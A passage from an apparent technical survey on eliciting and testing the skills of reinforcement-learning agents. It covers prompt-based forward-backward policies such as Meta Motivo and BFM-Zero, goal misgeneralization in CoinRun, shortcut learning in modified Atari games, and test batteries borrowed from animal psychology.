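| Right | Remains there | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Stay | Always stays | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | Goes left | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Stay | Goes right | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Suppose the rewards are 0 in the middle, 2 on the left and 3 on the right. Going left is worth $10\times2=20$, going right is worth 30, and waiting one step before going right is worth $9\times3=27$, so the agent should go right at once.

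A robot has far too many states for such a table, so forward-backward training approximates it with two neural networks, $F$ and $B$:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s'\mid s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

The backward network $B$ turns a state into a vector of $d$ numbers that describes the state as a destination. The forward network $F$ turns the current state, the action and the prompt into another vector of $d$ numbers, which describes where the agent will go from there. The factor $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data made up of state $s'$, and $\pi_z$ is the policy given prompt $z$.

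Putting this approximation into the formula for $Q$ gives $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z_r$, where

$$z_r=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[r(s)B(s)\right]\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r(s_i)B(s_i).$$

To compute the prompt $z$, the tester samples states from the training data, scores each one with the new reward function, multiplies the score by $B(s)$ and averages the results. For a target state $g$, the prompt is $B(g)$. Training pushes the policy to choose the action that maximizes $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$.

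For the three squares, suppose each makes up a third of the data, and $B$ gives $(1,0,0)$ for the middle, $(0,1,0)$ for the left and $(0,0,1)$ for the right. The vector $F$ is then three times the matching row of the table, for example $(0,30,0)$ for going left. The rewards 0, 2 and 3 give the prompt

$$z=\tfrac13\left[0\,(1,0,0)+2\,(0,1,0)+3\,(0,0,1)\right]=\left(0,\tfrac23,1\right).$$

Multiplying $F$ by $z$ gives 20 for left, 30 for right and 27 for waiting a step and then going right, as in the direct calculation. If the tester wants the agent in the left square instead, the prompt is $(0,1,0)$. Going left then scores 30, waiting a step and then going left scores 27, and going right scores 0.

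The two networks learn without any reward. Training adjusts their weights to bring the visits they predict from one state closer to the state that came next plus the discounted prediction from that next state. A tester who has only the policy can't compute these prompts, because the formula also needs $B$ and a sample of states.

### Meta Motivo

Tirinzoni and colleagues used the method to train Meta Motivo, a policy that controls a simulated human figure. The figure is so unstable that most untrained movement ends in a fall, and forward-backward training alone tends to produce a few useless behaviours. The researchers therefore added about 29 hours of recorded human motion and trained a network to distinguish the agent's movements from the recordings. The policy earned a bonus for movements the network could not distinguish from human ones.

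Meta Motivo accepts rewards, target poses and recorded motions. For a motion, the prompt is the average of $B$ over its frames. To make the figure follow the motion closely, the tester recomputes that average at every step over a short stretch of upcoming frames. Encoding a reward and running an episode of 300 steps took about 12 seconds.

The test covered 45 rewards, 50 poses and 990 motions that the researchers had kept out of training. On the rewards, Meta Motivo scored on average 61% as much as TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that the researchers trained from scratch on each reward. Meta Motivo reached the target pose in 48% of attempts, compared with 98% for TD3, and followed 83% of the new motions, compared with 94% for a specialist trained on each motion separately. A larger version, with 288 million weights instead of 25 million, scored 72% as much as TD3 on the rewards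 and reached the target pose in 66% of attempts.

Not all of Meta Motivo's 39% shortfall on the reward tasks comes from missing skills. When 50 people watched clips of these tasks, they judged that the two agents succeeded about equally often. They found Meta Motivo's movements more natural in 83% of comparisons and TD3's in 4%. TD3 had apparently earned some of its extra reward by moving in ways that no person would. The reward function allowed such movements, but the motion recordings used to train Meta Motivo discouraged them. On the pose tasks, the viewers judged that TD3 succeeded more often, which matched the scores.

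### BFM-Zero in simulation and on a real robot

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) extended the method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints. They trained the policy entirely in simulation, using 40 long motion recordings as the human examples, and then ran it on the real robot without further training. A BFM-Zero prompt is a vector of 256 numbers, and all prompts have the same magnitude.

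The real robot can't measure the simulator's full state, so the policy received only joint and balance readings from the last few time steps. Li and colleagues also used domain randomization, varying masses, friction and sensor noise in the simulator and occasionally pushing the robot. To measure how these changes affected performance, they trained an idealised version that received the full state, with no randomization in training or testing. The deployable model did 2.47% worse than the idealised one at tracking motions, 10.65% worse at reaching poses and 25.86% worse on rewards.

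The loss on rewards may come partly from how the prompt is computed. Li and colleagues suspect that random variation in the training data made the average of $r(s)B(s)$ less reliable. They repeated the calculation with different random samples of states, and the resulting prompts produced different behaviours. Scores were fairly consistent for walking slowly, but a few of the prompts for standing still did very badly. On the real robot, several prompts for the same arm-raising reward made it raise its arms in visibly different ways.

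A rough calculation shows why this can happen when few states earn the reward. BFM-Zero's standard sample has 400,000 states. If only 1 in 100,000 states earns the reward, the prompt depends on about four states, and about 2% of samples would contain none. The type of data also matters. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues computed prompts from the human recordings and from the agent's own training experience. The recordings gave better results for ordinary walking, but the agent's experience gave better results for turning on the spot, crouching and walking with bent knees. A tester who tried only one source would have underestimated the policy on some tasks.

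On the real robot, BFM-Zero danced, walked, sat down and moved between poses. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. When someone pulled it to the ground while it was prompted with a standing pose, it got up and returned to that pose. Li and colleagues didn't report success rates for these demonstrations, but they measured how closely the robot followed six motions. Its average error was 1.14, compared with 0.80 in the randomised simulator. The increase ranged from 8% for one dance to 63% for fast walking.

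They describe the average difference as only 0.0117 radians per joint, which seems to come from dividing the error by the number of joints. But the error is the straight-line distance between two lists of 29 joint angles, so a difference spread evenly across the joints would be about 0.06 radians, or 3.6 degrees, for each one.

Li and colleagues give a stronger reason to be cautious about simulated scores. When they removed the training penalties for faults such as jerky commands and slipping feet, the scores in simulation stayed about the same, and some improved, but the real robot became highly unstable.

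### Searching for a better prompt

Li and colleagues then bolted a 4 kg weight to the robot's torso and prompted it to stand on one leg. With the default prompt, $B$ of the target pose, the robot lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. They searched for a better prompt without changing the policy's parameters, and with the one they found, the robot stood on one leg for more than 15 seconds.

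They used the cross-entropy method, which draws many candidate prompts from around a starting point, tries each in the simulator, keeps the best few and draws the next batch from around those. After several rounds, the candidates cluster around prompts that work well.

The network could already balance on one leg with a 4 kg load and needed only a different prompt, a list of 256 numbers, to do so. A tester who had tried only the default prompt might have wrongly reported that it couldn't. Testers who report that such an agent can't do something should therefore state how many prompts they tried, how they searched for them and what the search was meant to maximise.

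The result doesn't show how much the search contributed, because Li and colleagues also changed the objective. They added a reward for keeping the right foot more than 15 cm above the ground and free of contact. The default prompt described a pose, while the search rewarded the robot for keeping its foot up, which is closer to what they wanted. Some of the improvement may have come from this clearer statement of the task. One could separate the two effects by computing a prompt from the new reward without any search and testing it with the same load.

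A failed search would be stronger evidence that the policy lacks a skill if the tester had first checked that the search works. For example, the tester could choose a skill that the policy is known to have and see how often a search from a random prompt finds it. If the search succeeds nine times out of ten, its failure on a similar task is some evidence that the policy lacks the skill for that task, but if it rarely succeeds, its failure is very weak evidence.

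Testing agents with default prompts can also rank them in the wrong order. Li and colleagues trained versions of BFM-Zero with prompts of different lengths. On rewards, the version with 1,024-number prompts scored 252, below the versions with 256 numbers (273) and 512 numbers (307). When they searched for better prompts on selected tasks, including some where the 1,024-number version had done badly, that version matched or beat those with 32 and 256 numbers. Its policy had evidently learned the tasks, but the averaging formula was worse at finding the right prompt in a larger space.

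Each run of the search tried 1,024 prompts in each of 20 rounds, and the researchers ran it three times with each of 20 combinations of settings, or about 1.2 million trials per task for each model. They reported the best combination, so the final scores are probably slightly inflated, as with any result chosen as the best of many attempts.

If a search can adjust enough numbers, it may also start to supply the skill rather than elicit it from the policy. A single prompt of 256 numbers can hardly contain instructions for balancing, because the policy still has to react to every wobble. But Li and colleagues also searched for a sequence of prompts, one for each time step, to improve a leap on a surface with altered friction, and this reduced the tracking error by about 29%. At 50 steps per second, such a sequence contains 12,800 numbers per second, while the motor commands for 29 joints contain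 only 1,450. The search could therefore have specified much of the leap itself, so its success is weaker evidence of what the policy had already learned.

In other tests, better prompts brought modest gains on average and large gains on a few tasks. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, argue that the usual formula gives too much weight to states that are common in the data. If a reward depends on a rarely visited region, the average mostly reflects other regions. Without new trials of the task, their method uses $F$ and $B$ to estimate which states the policy would visit with a given prompt, gives those states more weight, and adjusts the prompt to raise the estimated reward.

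Across 16 simulated tasks, this raised the average score of a standard forward-backward model from 592.5 to 627.2. The score barely changed for a walking figure that was already doing well, but rose from 125 to 190 on a running task. On a separate set of maze and manipulation tasks, average success rose only from 45% to 47%, and in one maze it fell from 68% to 63%. Asadulaev and colleagues also found that too many rounds of adjustment slightly lowered performance, probably because the search was exploiting errors in its estimate of the reward.

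No search method was best on all 16 tasks. When a simulated two-legged cheetah had to walk, the default prompt scored 544 and Asadulaev and colleagues' method scored 640, but an earlier method that adjusts the prompt through trial episodes scored 801. When a four-legged robot had to stand, the default scored 610 and the new method 660, but another earlier method scored 846. Taking the best score on each task from the default and these three methods would give an average of about 663.

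### Rewards that a prompt can't express

For some tasks, the right prompt may not exist. Suppose the vectors for the three squares had only two numbers, with $(1,0)$ for the left square, $(0,1)$ for the right and $(0,0)$ for the middle. Let the reward be 2 in the middle, 1 on the left and 0 on the right. An agent that stayed in the middle would collect 20. But the middle square contributes nothing to the average, so the prompt is $\left(\tfrac13,0\right)$ and the agent goes left for a total of 10. Raising the reward in the middle to 2,000 doesn't change the prompt, although an agent that stayed there would then collect 20,000.

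Zheng and colleagues proved that whenever the vectors are too short to represent the environment exactly, the error in the predicted value is arbitrarily large for some rewards. An exact representation needs at least one number for every pair of a state and an action, which makes nine in their version of the three squares. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so an exact representation would need infinitely many numbers. So no practical model can find the best behaviour for every possible reward, however large its networks are.

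This rules out a universal guarantee but leaves open how often useful rewards fall into the gap. According to Li and colleagues, $B$ tends to keep the features that best summarise how states connect over long periods, and a reward for walking forwards or raising an arm may depend mostly on such features. Meta Motivo's results give this some support, since viewers thought it succeeded on the reward tasks about as often as agents trained for each one.

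A tester can also check whether the conversion preserves a particular reward. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) explain in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that optimal behaviour is guaranteed only for rewards that are weighted sums of the learned features. The tester can therefore find the weighted sum closest to the new reward and compare the two across a sample of states. In the example with two numbers, the closest sum gives 0 in the middle square instead of 2,000. After such a mismatch, a low score would not show that the agent lacks the skill, because the prompt did not describe the task.

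Zheng and colleagues found a separate problem with training. The policy depends on $F$, but $F$ is supposed to predict where that policy will go, so each keeps changing as the other learns. The usual proof that this kind of training settles on an answer doesn't apply, and whether it reliably settles is an open question. Even with three squares, the standard method's predicted visits were still off by about 0.04 after 100,000 training steps.

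A simpler version predicts the visits of one fixed policy, the one that collected the data, and then improves on that policy once. Its errors on the three squares fell below one ten-millionth. It scored higher than the standard method in eight of ten larger test domains, though several of the differences were within the noise. The largest gain was on a four-legged robot, from 246 to 645. Because the method improves the policy only once, the result may fall short on tasks that need several rounds of improvement.

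The choice of training prompts also matters. Many methods draw them at random from all directions, but a body can move in a limited number of ways, and in a space of hundreds of dimensions most random directions have little to do with any of them. Bendib and colleagues proved that if the total variation in reward between policies stays the same, the average variation shrinks in proportion to $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the prompt. For example, if policies differ in ten directions with a variance of 1 in each, the average is 0.31 for prompts of 32 numbers but only 0.04 for prompts of 256. With large prompts, the agent therefore spends much of its training on tasks where good and bad behaviour earn almost the same reward. When they instead drew the training prompts from behaviour in the data, performance on new tasks rose by 20% on average.

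### Objectives that aren't sums of rewards

Some objectives, such as pressing each of two buttons half the time, don't correspond to any reward function on states and actions. If one button brings a higher reward, the best policy always presses that one. If the rewards are equal, every policy is equally good, and ordinary forward-backward training doesn't favour the even mixture. Similarly, a reward that depends only on the current state can't express "slide at most three times in ten" unless the state includes a running count. Richens and colleagues recovered a world model from goals of this kind.

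Bagatella and colleagues widened the range of objectives by training policies that also earn a bonus for acting unpredictably. The prompt's direction sets the task, and its length sets how random the behaviour is, from uniform choice at zero length to a fixed action at the maximum. For a new objective, a tester samples many prompts, estimates which states the agent would visit under each, and picks the prompt that best meets the objective. They proved that an ideal version of this family, with unlimited capacity, contains a nearly optimal policy for any smooth objective, but the proof doesn't show how to find the right prompt.

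Both methods were tested in a simple environment where the agent's first action decides where it stays, with 1,024 prompts sampled for each. Both scored 0.99 on ordinary rewards when an additional model predicted the visits. When the objective was to spread out as evenly as possible, the standard method scored 0.37 and the new one 0.90. The low score is fairly good evidence that the standard policies lacked the behaviour, because the search was broad, the environment was tiny and there was a known reason for the failure. Searching longer would probably not have raised the score, but a different kind of training did.

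### Behaviour beyond the training data

A prompt can only elicit behavior that the policy learned in training, and what Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero learned depended heavily on recordings of human motion. Meta Motivo struggles with movements on the ground, which are unlike most of its recordings. It also can't handle objects or find its way around a room, because it senses only its own body. Li and colleagues say that BFM-Zero is also limited by its dependence on the training motions. A version they trained on a different set of recordings performed worse when prompted with rewards.

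The policies do more than replay the recordings. Li and colleagues ran BFM-Zero with 1,000 random prompts for ten seconds each and compared the results with 862 clips from the training motions. Most of the random behaviours differed considerably from even the closest clip. A tester can use the same procedure to survey what an agent might do without having a task in mind, but the survey will miss rare behaviours. In this survey, only 26% of the clips were the closest match to at least one run.

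Large sets of motion recordings don't exist for four-legged robots. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) found that when such a robot explored with random prompts, its experience lacked variety and it learned to drag its feet. Their method instead sends the robot towards states that are rare in its past experience, giving a state that is ten times rarer than another a hundred times the weight. They also added a penalty for unnatural gaits.

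In simulation, the resulting policy did better than the alternatives at high speeds and steep tilts. It also ran on a real Unitree Go2, where an operator set its speed, tilt and height with a joystick. It did worse than some alternatives at small tilts, probably because it had spent less of its training near the normal standing position. Hu and colleagues had chosen what to explore, using speed for the walking tasks and tilt for the others. A tester who knew this could predict which requests the policy would handle badly. Hu and colleagues expect failures on tasks far outside the data the robot collected.

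The prompt describes the task but not the physics of the agent's world. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained promptable agents in a grid of coloured squares and found that they adapted to new rewards in one fixed layout but failed when training included several layouts. A humanoid trained and tested under varying wind and gravity also tracked motions less accurately than one trained and tested under normal conditions. Giving the policy an estimate of the current physics, inferred from its recent experience, recovered much of the lost performance. A failure in altered surroundings may therefore mean that the agent can't detect what has changed, even though its prompt is correct.

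### Policies with no goal input

None of these methods applies directly to an agent without a goal input. A new reward function is useful only for training such an agent further, which changes its weights.

Some of these agents may have trained on several rewards without any sign of which one applied. Grigsby and colleagues note that such a policy learns an average behaviour that is generally not the best for any single task. Suppose a maze has a left and a right exit, each of which earns the reward in half the episodes, and the agent has time to reach only one. If nothing in the picture shows which exit counts, the agent can't succeed more than half the time, even if it can find either one.

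A tester can still use any goal that the agent observes, as Mini and colleagues did by moving the cheese. In the maze with two exits, the tester could block the left exit and see whether the agent reaches the right-hand one. This works only if the policy has learned to respond to what the tester changes.

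## Changing the game or the level

A policy with no goal input still responds to its surroundings, so a tester can change the game instead of the policy's weights. The most useful changes separate things that always appeared together in training. If the agent then fails, the tester can often see which one it relied on.

### CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that just ran to the right earned as much as one that looked for the coin.

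In the test, the researchers put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies all the way to the far end, but it generally ignored the coin. Its reward fell, although it still had nearly all the skills the game requires.

The researchers then trained more agents, each with the coin moved in a larger share of the training levels. Moving it in just 2% of them greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin in the test, and larger shares reduced this further. The effect of such a small share is surprising because an agent that simply ran to the right would still have earned almost full reward in training. If such an agent touched half of the moved coins by accident, it would have missed the coin in only 1% of its training levels.

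Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied the training levels differently, placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level. The trained agent collected coins wherever they were in the level, even though it had never seen one near the start. Running to the far wall no longer worked well enough in training, so the agent learned a different behavior that also worked when the coin was elsewhere.

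### What the reward leaves out

An agent's reward can also overstate its ability to find coins. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always on the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random between three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%, because many coins lay on its path, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it looked for coins.

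The gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the trained agent was looking for coins. The agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava, and an agent that survives longer runs into more coins. Armstrong and colleagues also watched it play, and in one level it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

A cleaner comparison uses the same agent and hides the coin. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with the coin at the far end earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it must have been hitting the coins mostly by accident. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar comparison, but that agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so it may have had a weak tendency to go for coins.

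Armstrong and colleagues also got their agent to collect more coins by training it a little further. Their company's proprietary method used unlabelled pictures from the new levels to propose two possible goals, and a person chose between them. After 100,000 more steps, a two-thousandth of the original training, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins. This fits the idea that the agent could already navigate and only needed a new goal, though the comparison lacks an agent trained from scratch for the same 100,000 steps.

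A tester can distinguish an agent's skill from its choice of destination by recording more than the reward. In CoinRun, an agent that falls into the lava and one that runs past the coin to the far end both earn 0, but only the first has failed to get through the level. The researchers counted how often each agent died or got stuck, as a measure of skill, and separately how often it reached the far end without the coin.

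In most games, it is less obvious what to count. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes a general test, which asks whether some goal explains the agent's path better than a set of fixed reactions does. For a path $\tau$, the two probabilities are

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $R$ runs over possible reward functions and $d$ over simple "devices", which react in a fixed way to whatever is in front of them. The weight $\eta$ is the plausibility of each $R$ or $d$ before anyone sees the path. If the reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the larger of the two, the agent is probably pursuing some other goal.

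The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they had constructed to imitate different kinds of agent. The probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for one that led straight to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that wandered at random. The calculation is easy on such a small grid because a program can list every possible goal. It quickly becomes infeasible in a large game, so a tester usually has to guess what the agent might be heading for and design a test for each guess.

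### Finding the agent's actual destination

The CoinRun agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level, or just to move right. Both behaviors lead to the same place if the wall is solid, so the researchers made it permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through and kept going every time, which indicates that it had learned to move right.

The agent's training makes this result more surprising. The training algorithm guided the policy with a second network, the critic, which predicted future reward. The critic predicted the most reward when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The policy had therefore learned a different behaviour from the one the critic rated highest. A tester relying only on the critic's predictions would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

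In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 mazes, not counting those where it had to cross the line to get there. It had evidently learned to seek colour rather than shape. Nothing in training had indicated which of the two mattered, so this isn't really a mistake, but a tester would need to know about the preference before using either object to steer the agent.

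The cue doesn't have to match the reward perfectly. In the game Keys and Chests, an agent earned reward only by opening chests, each of which used up one key. Its training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers gave it levels with twice as many keys as chests, it often went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. It sometimes got stuck trying to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

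### Rewriting Atari games

Many deep reinforcement-learning experiments use games from the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Professional developers wrote these games for people to play, so researchers can't easily tailor them to a theory, but the games also lack the variations testers need. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced a tool that adds them, with 50 variations of 16 games.

The tool works by editing the console's memory. An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of memory, where the running game stores values such as the players' positions. Researchers normally run the games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console and lets them overwrite these bytes. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, they can hold the cars still by writing the same positions for them after every step. The rest of the game works as before.

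*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) used the tool mainly to make games easier. An agent that fails at a harder version may not be good enough. But if an easier version needs only skills that the original game required, a lower score suggests that the agent had been getting its points without those skills.

The clearest example is Pong, a simple form of table tennis. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height nearly always reveals the ball's height. In the changed version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, which makes it easier to beat. One agent that had learned from screen pixels nevertheless fell to an average score of about −15, equivalent to losing 21–6 in a game played to 21 points. The agent had learned to position its paddle by watching the opponent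 instead of the ball.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. The agent relies on a cue that predicts the correct action in training but is not what makes it correct. A shortcut can lead to goal misgeneralization, as in CoinRun, where running to the right was a shortcut to the coin. But the Pong agent need not have acquired another goal. It may have been "trying" to return the ball, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, with a bad method of locating it.

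### How widespread the drops were

Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with several algorithms, including PPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy, and IMPALA, which learns from many copies of the game at once. Training generally lasted 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. The researchers then tested each agent in modified versions of its game without further training. The IMPALA agents lost more than half their score in 10 of the 15 games. In Freeway, agents did badly at crossing the road even when no cars were moving.

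People mostly did better in the easier versions than in the original games. The researchers kept the results of 128 of the 160 people who completed this part of the study, according to the appendix, though the main text also gives the number as 134. The text gives the number of variations as 30, but the full list has 32. These differences are too small to affect the overall comparison.

The comparison depends on what the person and the agent knew beforehand. A person who sees parked cars knows what they are and that crossing is now safe. The agent had only played one game, in which the cars always moved. Its failure shows that this training did not produce a flexible skill, but the same network might have learned one from more varied games.

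The paper's title is far broader than the experiments can support. Each agent had trained on a single unmodified game, so the results are good evidence about one common way of training game-playing agents but very little evidence about AI systems in general, especially language models or agents trained on many kinds of task.

The same group obtained similar results with rebuilt versions of the games. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games, with three training runs for each, and tested them on modified versions. The agents did worse on most of the changes, including simplifications, and improved on only a few. Training was shorter than in the earlier work, at 10 million steps per game.

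The researchers note that small differences in programming, or even in how a game generates random numbers, can prevent an agent trained in one simulator from playing in another, so they trained their agents in the rebuilt games. A tester examining an agent trained on the original games should first run it in the rebuilt but otherwise unmodified version. If its score drops there, later failures may be unrelated to the intended change.

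### Unfamiliar input or missing skill

Some agents fail after a change because the picture is unfamiliar, not because they lack the skill, as with the agent whose view Shah and colleagues turned upside down. Some of the JAXtari agents also failed when the researchers swapped only the images of objects and kept the gameplay the same. The right actions were the same as before, so these agents can't have failed for lack of skill.

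The HackAtari experiments included agents that don't depend on the raw picture in this way. Some used object masks, which are simplified images that keep the important objects and hide most other detail. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) describes tests of such agents on changes in colour, layout and gameplay. Delfosse and colleagues found that colour changes barely affected the object-based agents but gameplay changes still often lowered their scores, so unfamiliar colours can't explain all of the failures.

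This answers the objection about colours well, but a situation can be unfamiliar in other ways. In normal Pong, the opponent's paddle is rarely far from the ball's height. When the opponent stands still, the combination of positions is new to the agent, even if it receives them as a plain list of numbers. The failure shows that whatever ability the agent had did not work in these situations, but it doesn't prove that the agent couldn't follow a ball under any input.

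The Pong results don't fully fit the reply either. Agents with object masks kept an average score of about +12 against the stationary opponent, while the pixel-based PPO agent fell to −15. The masks apparently made it easier to learn from the ball, or harder to learn the shortcut. The amount of training may also explain part of the difference, since some of the agents with masks trained for only 40 million frames. A pixel-based agent's failure doesn't show that reinforcement learning in ordinary Pong can't produce an agent that handles a stationary opponent.

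To examine the shortcut more directly, a tester can pause the game while the ball is heading toward the agent and move only the opponent's paddle. The correct action stays the same, so an agent that follows the ball should choose the same action as before. The tester can then put the paddle back and move only the ball. If the agent's choices change with the paddle but not with the ball, it is using the paddle as its cue. JAXtari makes this kind of test easy because researchers can edit object positions between steps.

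To find out what the agent can still do, the tester could keep the opponent stationary but show the agent a picture in which the opponent's paddle follows the ball. If the agent starts returning shots again, it can still move its own paddle to a given height in time. But the edited picture shows it where the ball is, much as a route painted on the floor would show the maze agent where to go, so a high score would be evidence that the agent can control its paddle, not that it can follow the ball.

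### Changes that alter the task

A lower score is also hard to interpret if the change has made fewer points available. In Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to rescue a young kangaroo and can earn points by punching monkeys. One HackAtari variation removes the dangers, including enemies that agents could score points from. Suppose an agent normally earns 1,000 points from monkeys and 500 from climbing. If the monkeys disappear and it climbs as well as before, its score falls by two-thirds. To tell whether its climbing has got worse, the tester has to record how far it climbs.

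In *JAXtari*, Delfosse and colleagues warn that some changes alter the goal, the difficulty or the best way to play, so they recommend reporting changes to the picture, gameplay and reward separately. Each kind of change supports a different conclusion.

| Change | What stays the same | What a lower score could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Give the monkeys a new image | Rules and best actions | The agent doesn't recognise them |
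| Make the Pong opponent stand still | Appearance of the objects and scoring | The agent relied on the opponent's movement |
| Move the ladders in Kangaroo | Goal and basic movements | The agent had memorised a route, or can't find a new one |
| Take away points for punching | Picture and movement | The scoring changed, but the agent plays as before |

In the last row, the agent keeps punching because a trained policy doesn't use the reward function when it runs. Only a change the agent can see, such as a different score on the screen, could affect its play. The lower score is therefore not evidence about whether the agent could have learned to stop.

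HackAtari can stop monkeys from appearing by editing the console's memory, but it can't move the ladders, because their positions are stored in the game program instead. Researchers can move the ladders in JAXtari because they have rewritten the game's rules and drawings as ordinary code. If an agent then fails with moved ladders, there are still at least two possible explanations, and telling them apart takes further tests, such as moving one ladder a small distance and then larger distances. Researchers who build batteries of graded tests do this more systematically.

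### Varied training levels

Training on many levels does not help if the feature that matters is the same in all of them. The CoinRun agent learned from 100,000 levels to handle new arrangements of obstacles, but it had no reason to look for the coin because the coin was always in the same place. Moving the coin in a small share of levels changed what the agent learned far more than another 100,000 levels of the original kind probably would have.

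How much variety is enough depends on the task. In a maze experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained agents with cheese placed at random within a region at the top right, using regions of different sizes. Agents trained with larger regions found cheese elsewhere more often, but they still used location as a cue until the region was quite large. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that, among language-model agents trained to use software tools, shortcuts largely disappeared once a misleading cue matched the task in less than about 80% of training cases. In CoinRun, the shortcut was already much weaker when the cue matched the task in about 98% of cases, so neither figure is a general threshold.

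Variety over the course of an episode can matter as much as variety in layout. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid world where apples earned a point and collisions with monsters lost one. The agents could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. One agent trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In a 200-step test, it destroyed most of the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step episodes.

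These results affect how a tester should interpret success as well as failure. If an agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level finds one slightly to the left of the wall, it has only repeated what it did in training. Finding a coin near the start is much better evidence of a general ability. A score of 100% on the same test can therefore mean different things for two agents trained on different levels. Agents trained on a wide range of generated tasks, such as the physics puzzles in the Kinetix simulator, need tests outside that range.

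The most promising features to change are those that stayed fixed in training and were closely tied to reward, such as the coin's position, the opponent's movement in Pong, the ratio of keys to chests or the length of an episode. The tester should change one of them and keep everything else within the range the agent has experienced. It also helps to know how often, if ever, that feature varied in training, since even a few exceptions can make a large difference.

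If the developer's records are missing but the program that generates the levels is available, the tester can produce a few thousand levels and look for patterns. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly reveal that the coin was elsewhere in 2% of levels, but it would have about a 90% chance of missing an exception that occurred in one level out of 10,000. If the tester has only the trained policy, they have to guess which features were fixed.

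Published examples give little idea of how often such guesses will succeed. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, and they suggest measuring what share of the features held fixed in training cause it when varied. Such a study could test only some combinations of features. With 20 fixed features, changing each one alone takes only 20 tests, but there are 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, so some researchers use a program to search for situations in which the agent fails.

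## Test batteries borrowed from animal psychology

Animal psychologists also can't tell their subjects to do their best, so they design sets of tests whose combined results favour one explanation of an animal's behaviour over the others. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes two mistakes that such tests guard against. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, but its owner was unconsciously giving it cues to the right answer. Researchers made the opposite mistake with dogs. They put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, so the researchers concluded that dogs lacked object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when out of sight. Later work showed that the container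 had distracted the dogs, and other tests suggest that they do have object permanence.

### Excluding simpler explanations

Suppose a ball rolls to the left and disappears behind a wall, and an agent goes behind the wall and gets it. Burden and colleagues point out that the agent may have a habit of going forward and turning left that earned rewards in the past. A failure is ambiguous too, because the agent may just be bad at navigating.

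A tester can separate these explanations by adding versions of the test in which simpler rules fail.

| What the agent does | One wall, on the left | One wall, on the right | Three identical walls | One wall; lights go out while the ball is in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes forward, then left | Passes | Fails | Passes 1 in 3 | Passes if the wall is on the left |
| Goes behind the largest wall | Passes | Passes | Passes 1 in 3 | Passes |
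| Goes where it last saw the ball | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Works out where the ball is | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last two tests come from experiments with primates and day-old chicks, respectively. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) used both in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* because each detects a rule that the other does not.

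The tester also needs controls that keep the layout but don't require the skill. If the agent doesn't reach the ball even when the wall is transparent, its failure with a solid wall is little evidence that it lacks object permanence. Varying the difficulty also helps the tester find the cause of failure. If the agent succeeds less often as the ball stays hidden for longer, it probably has a weak memory, but if its success falls only with distance, it probably has trouble getting to the ball.

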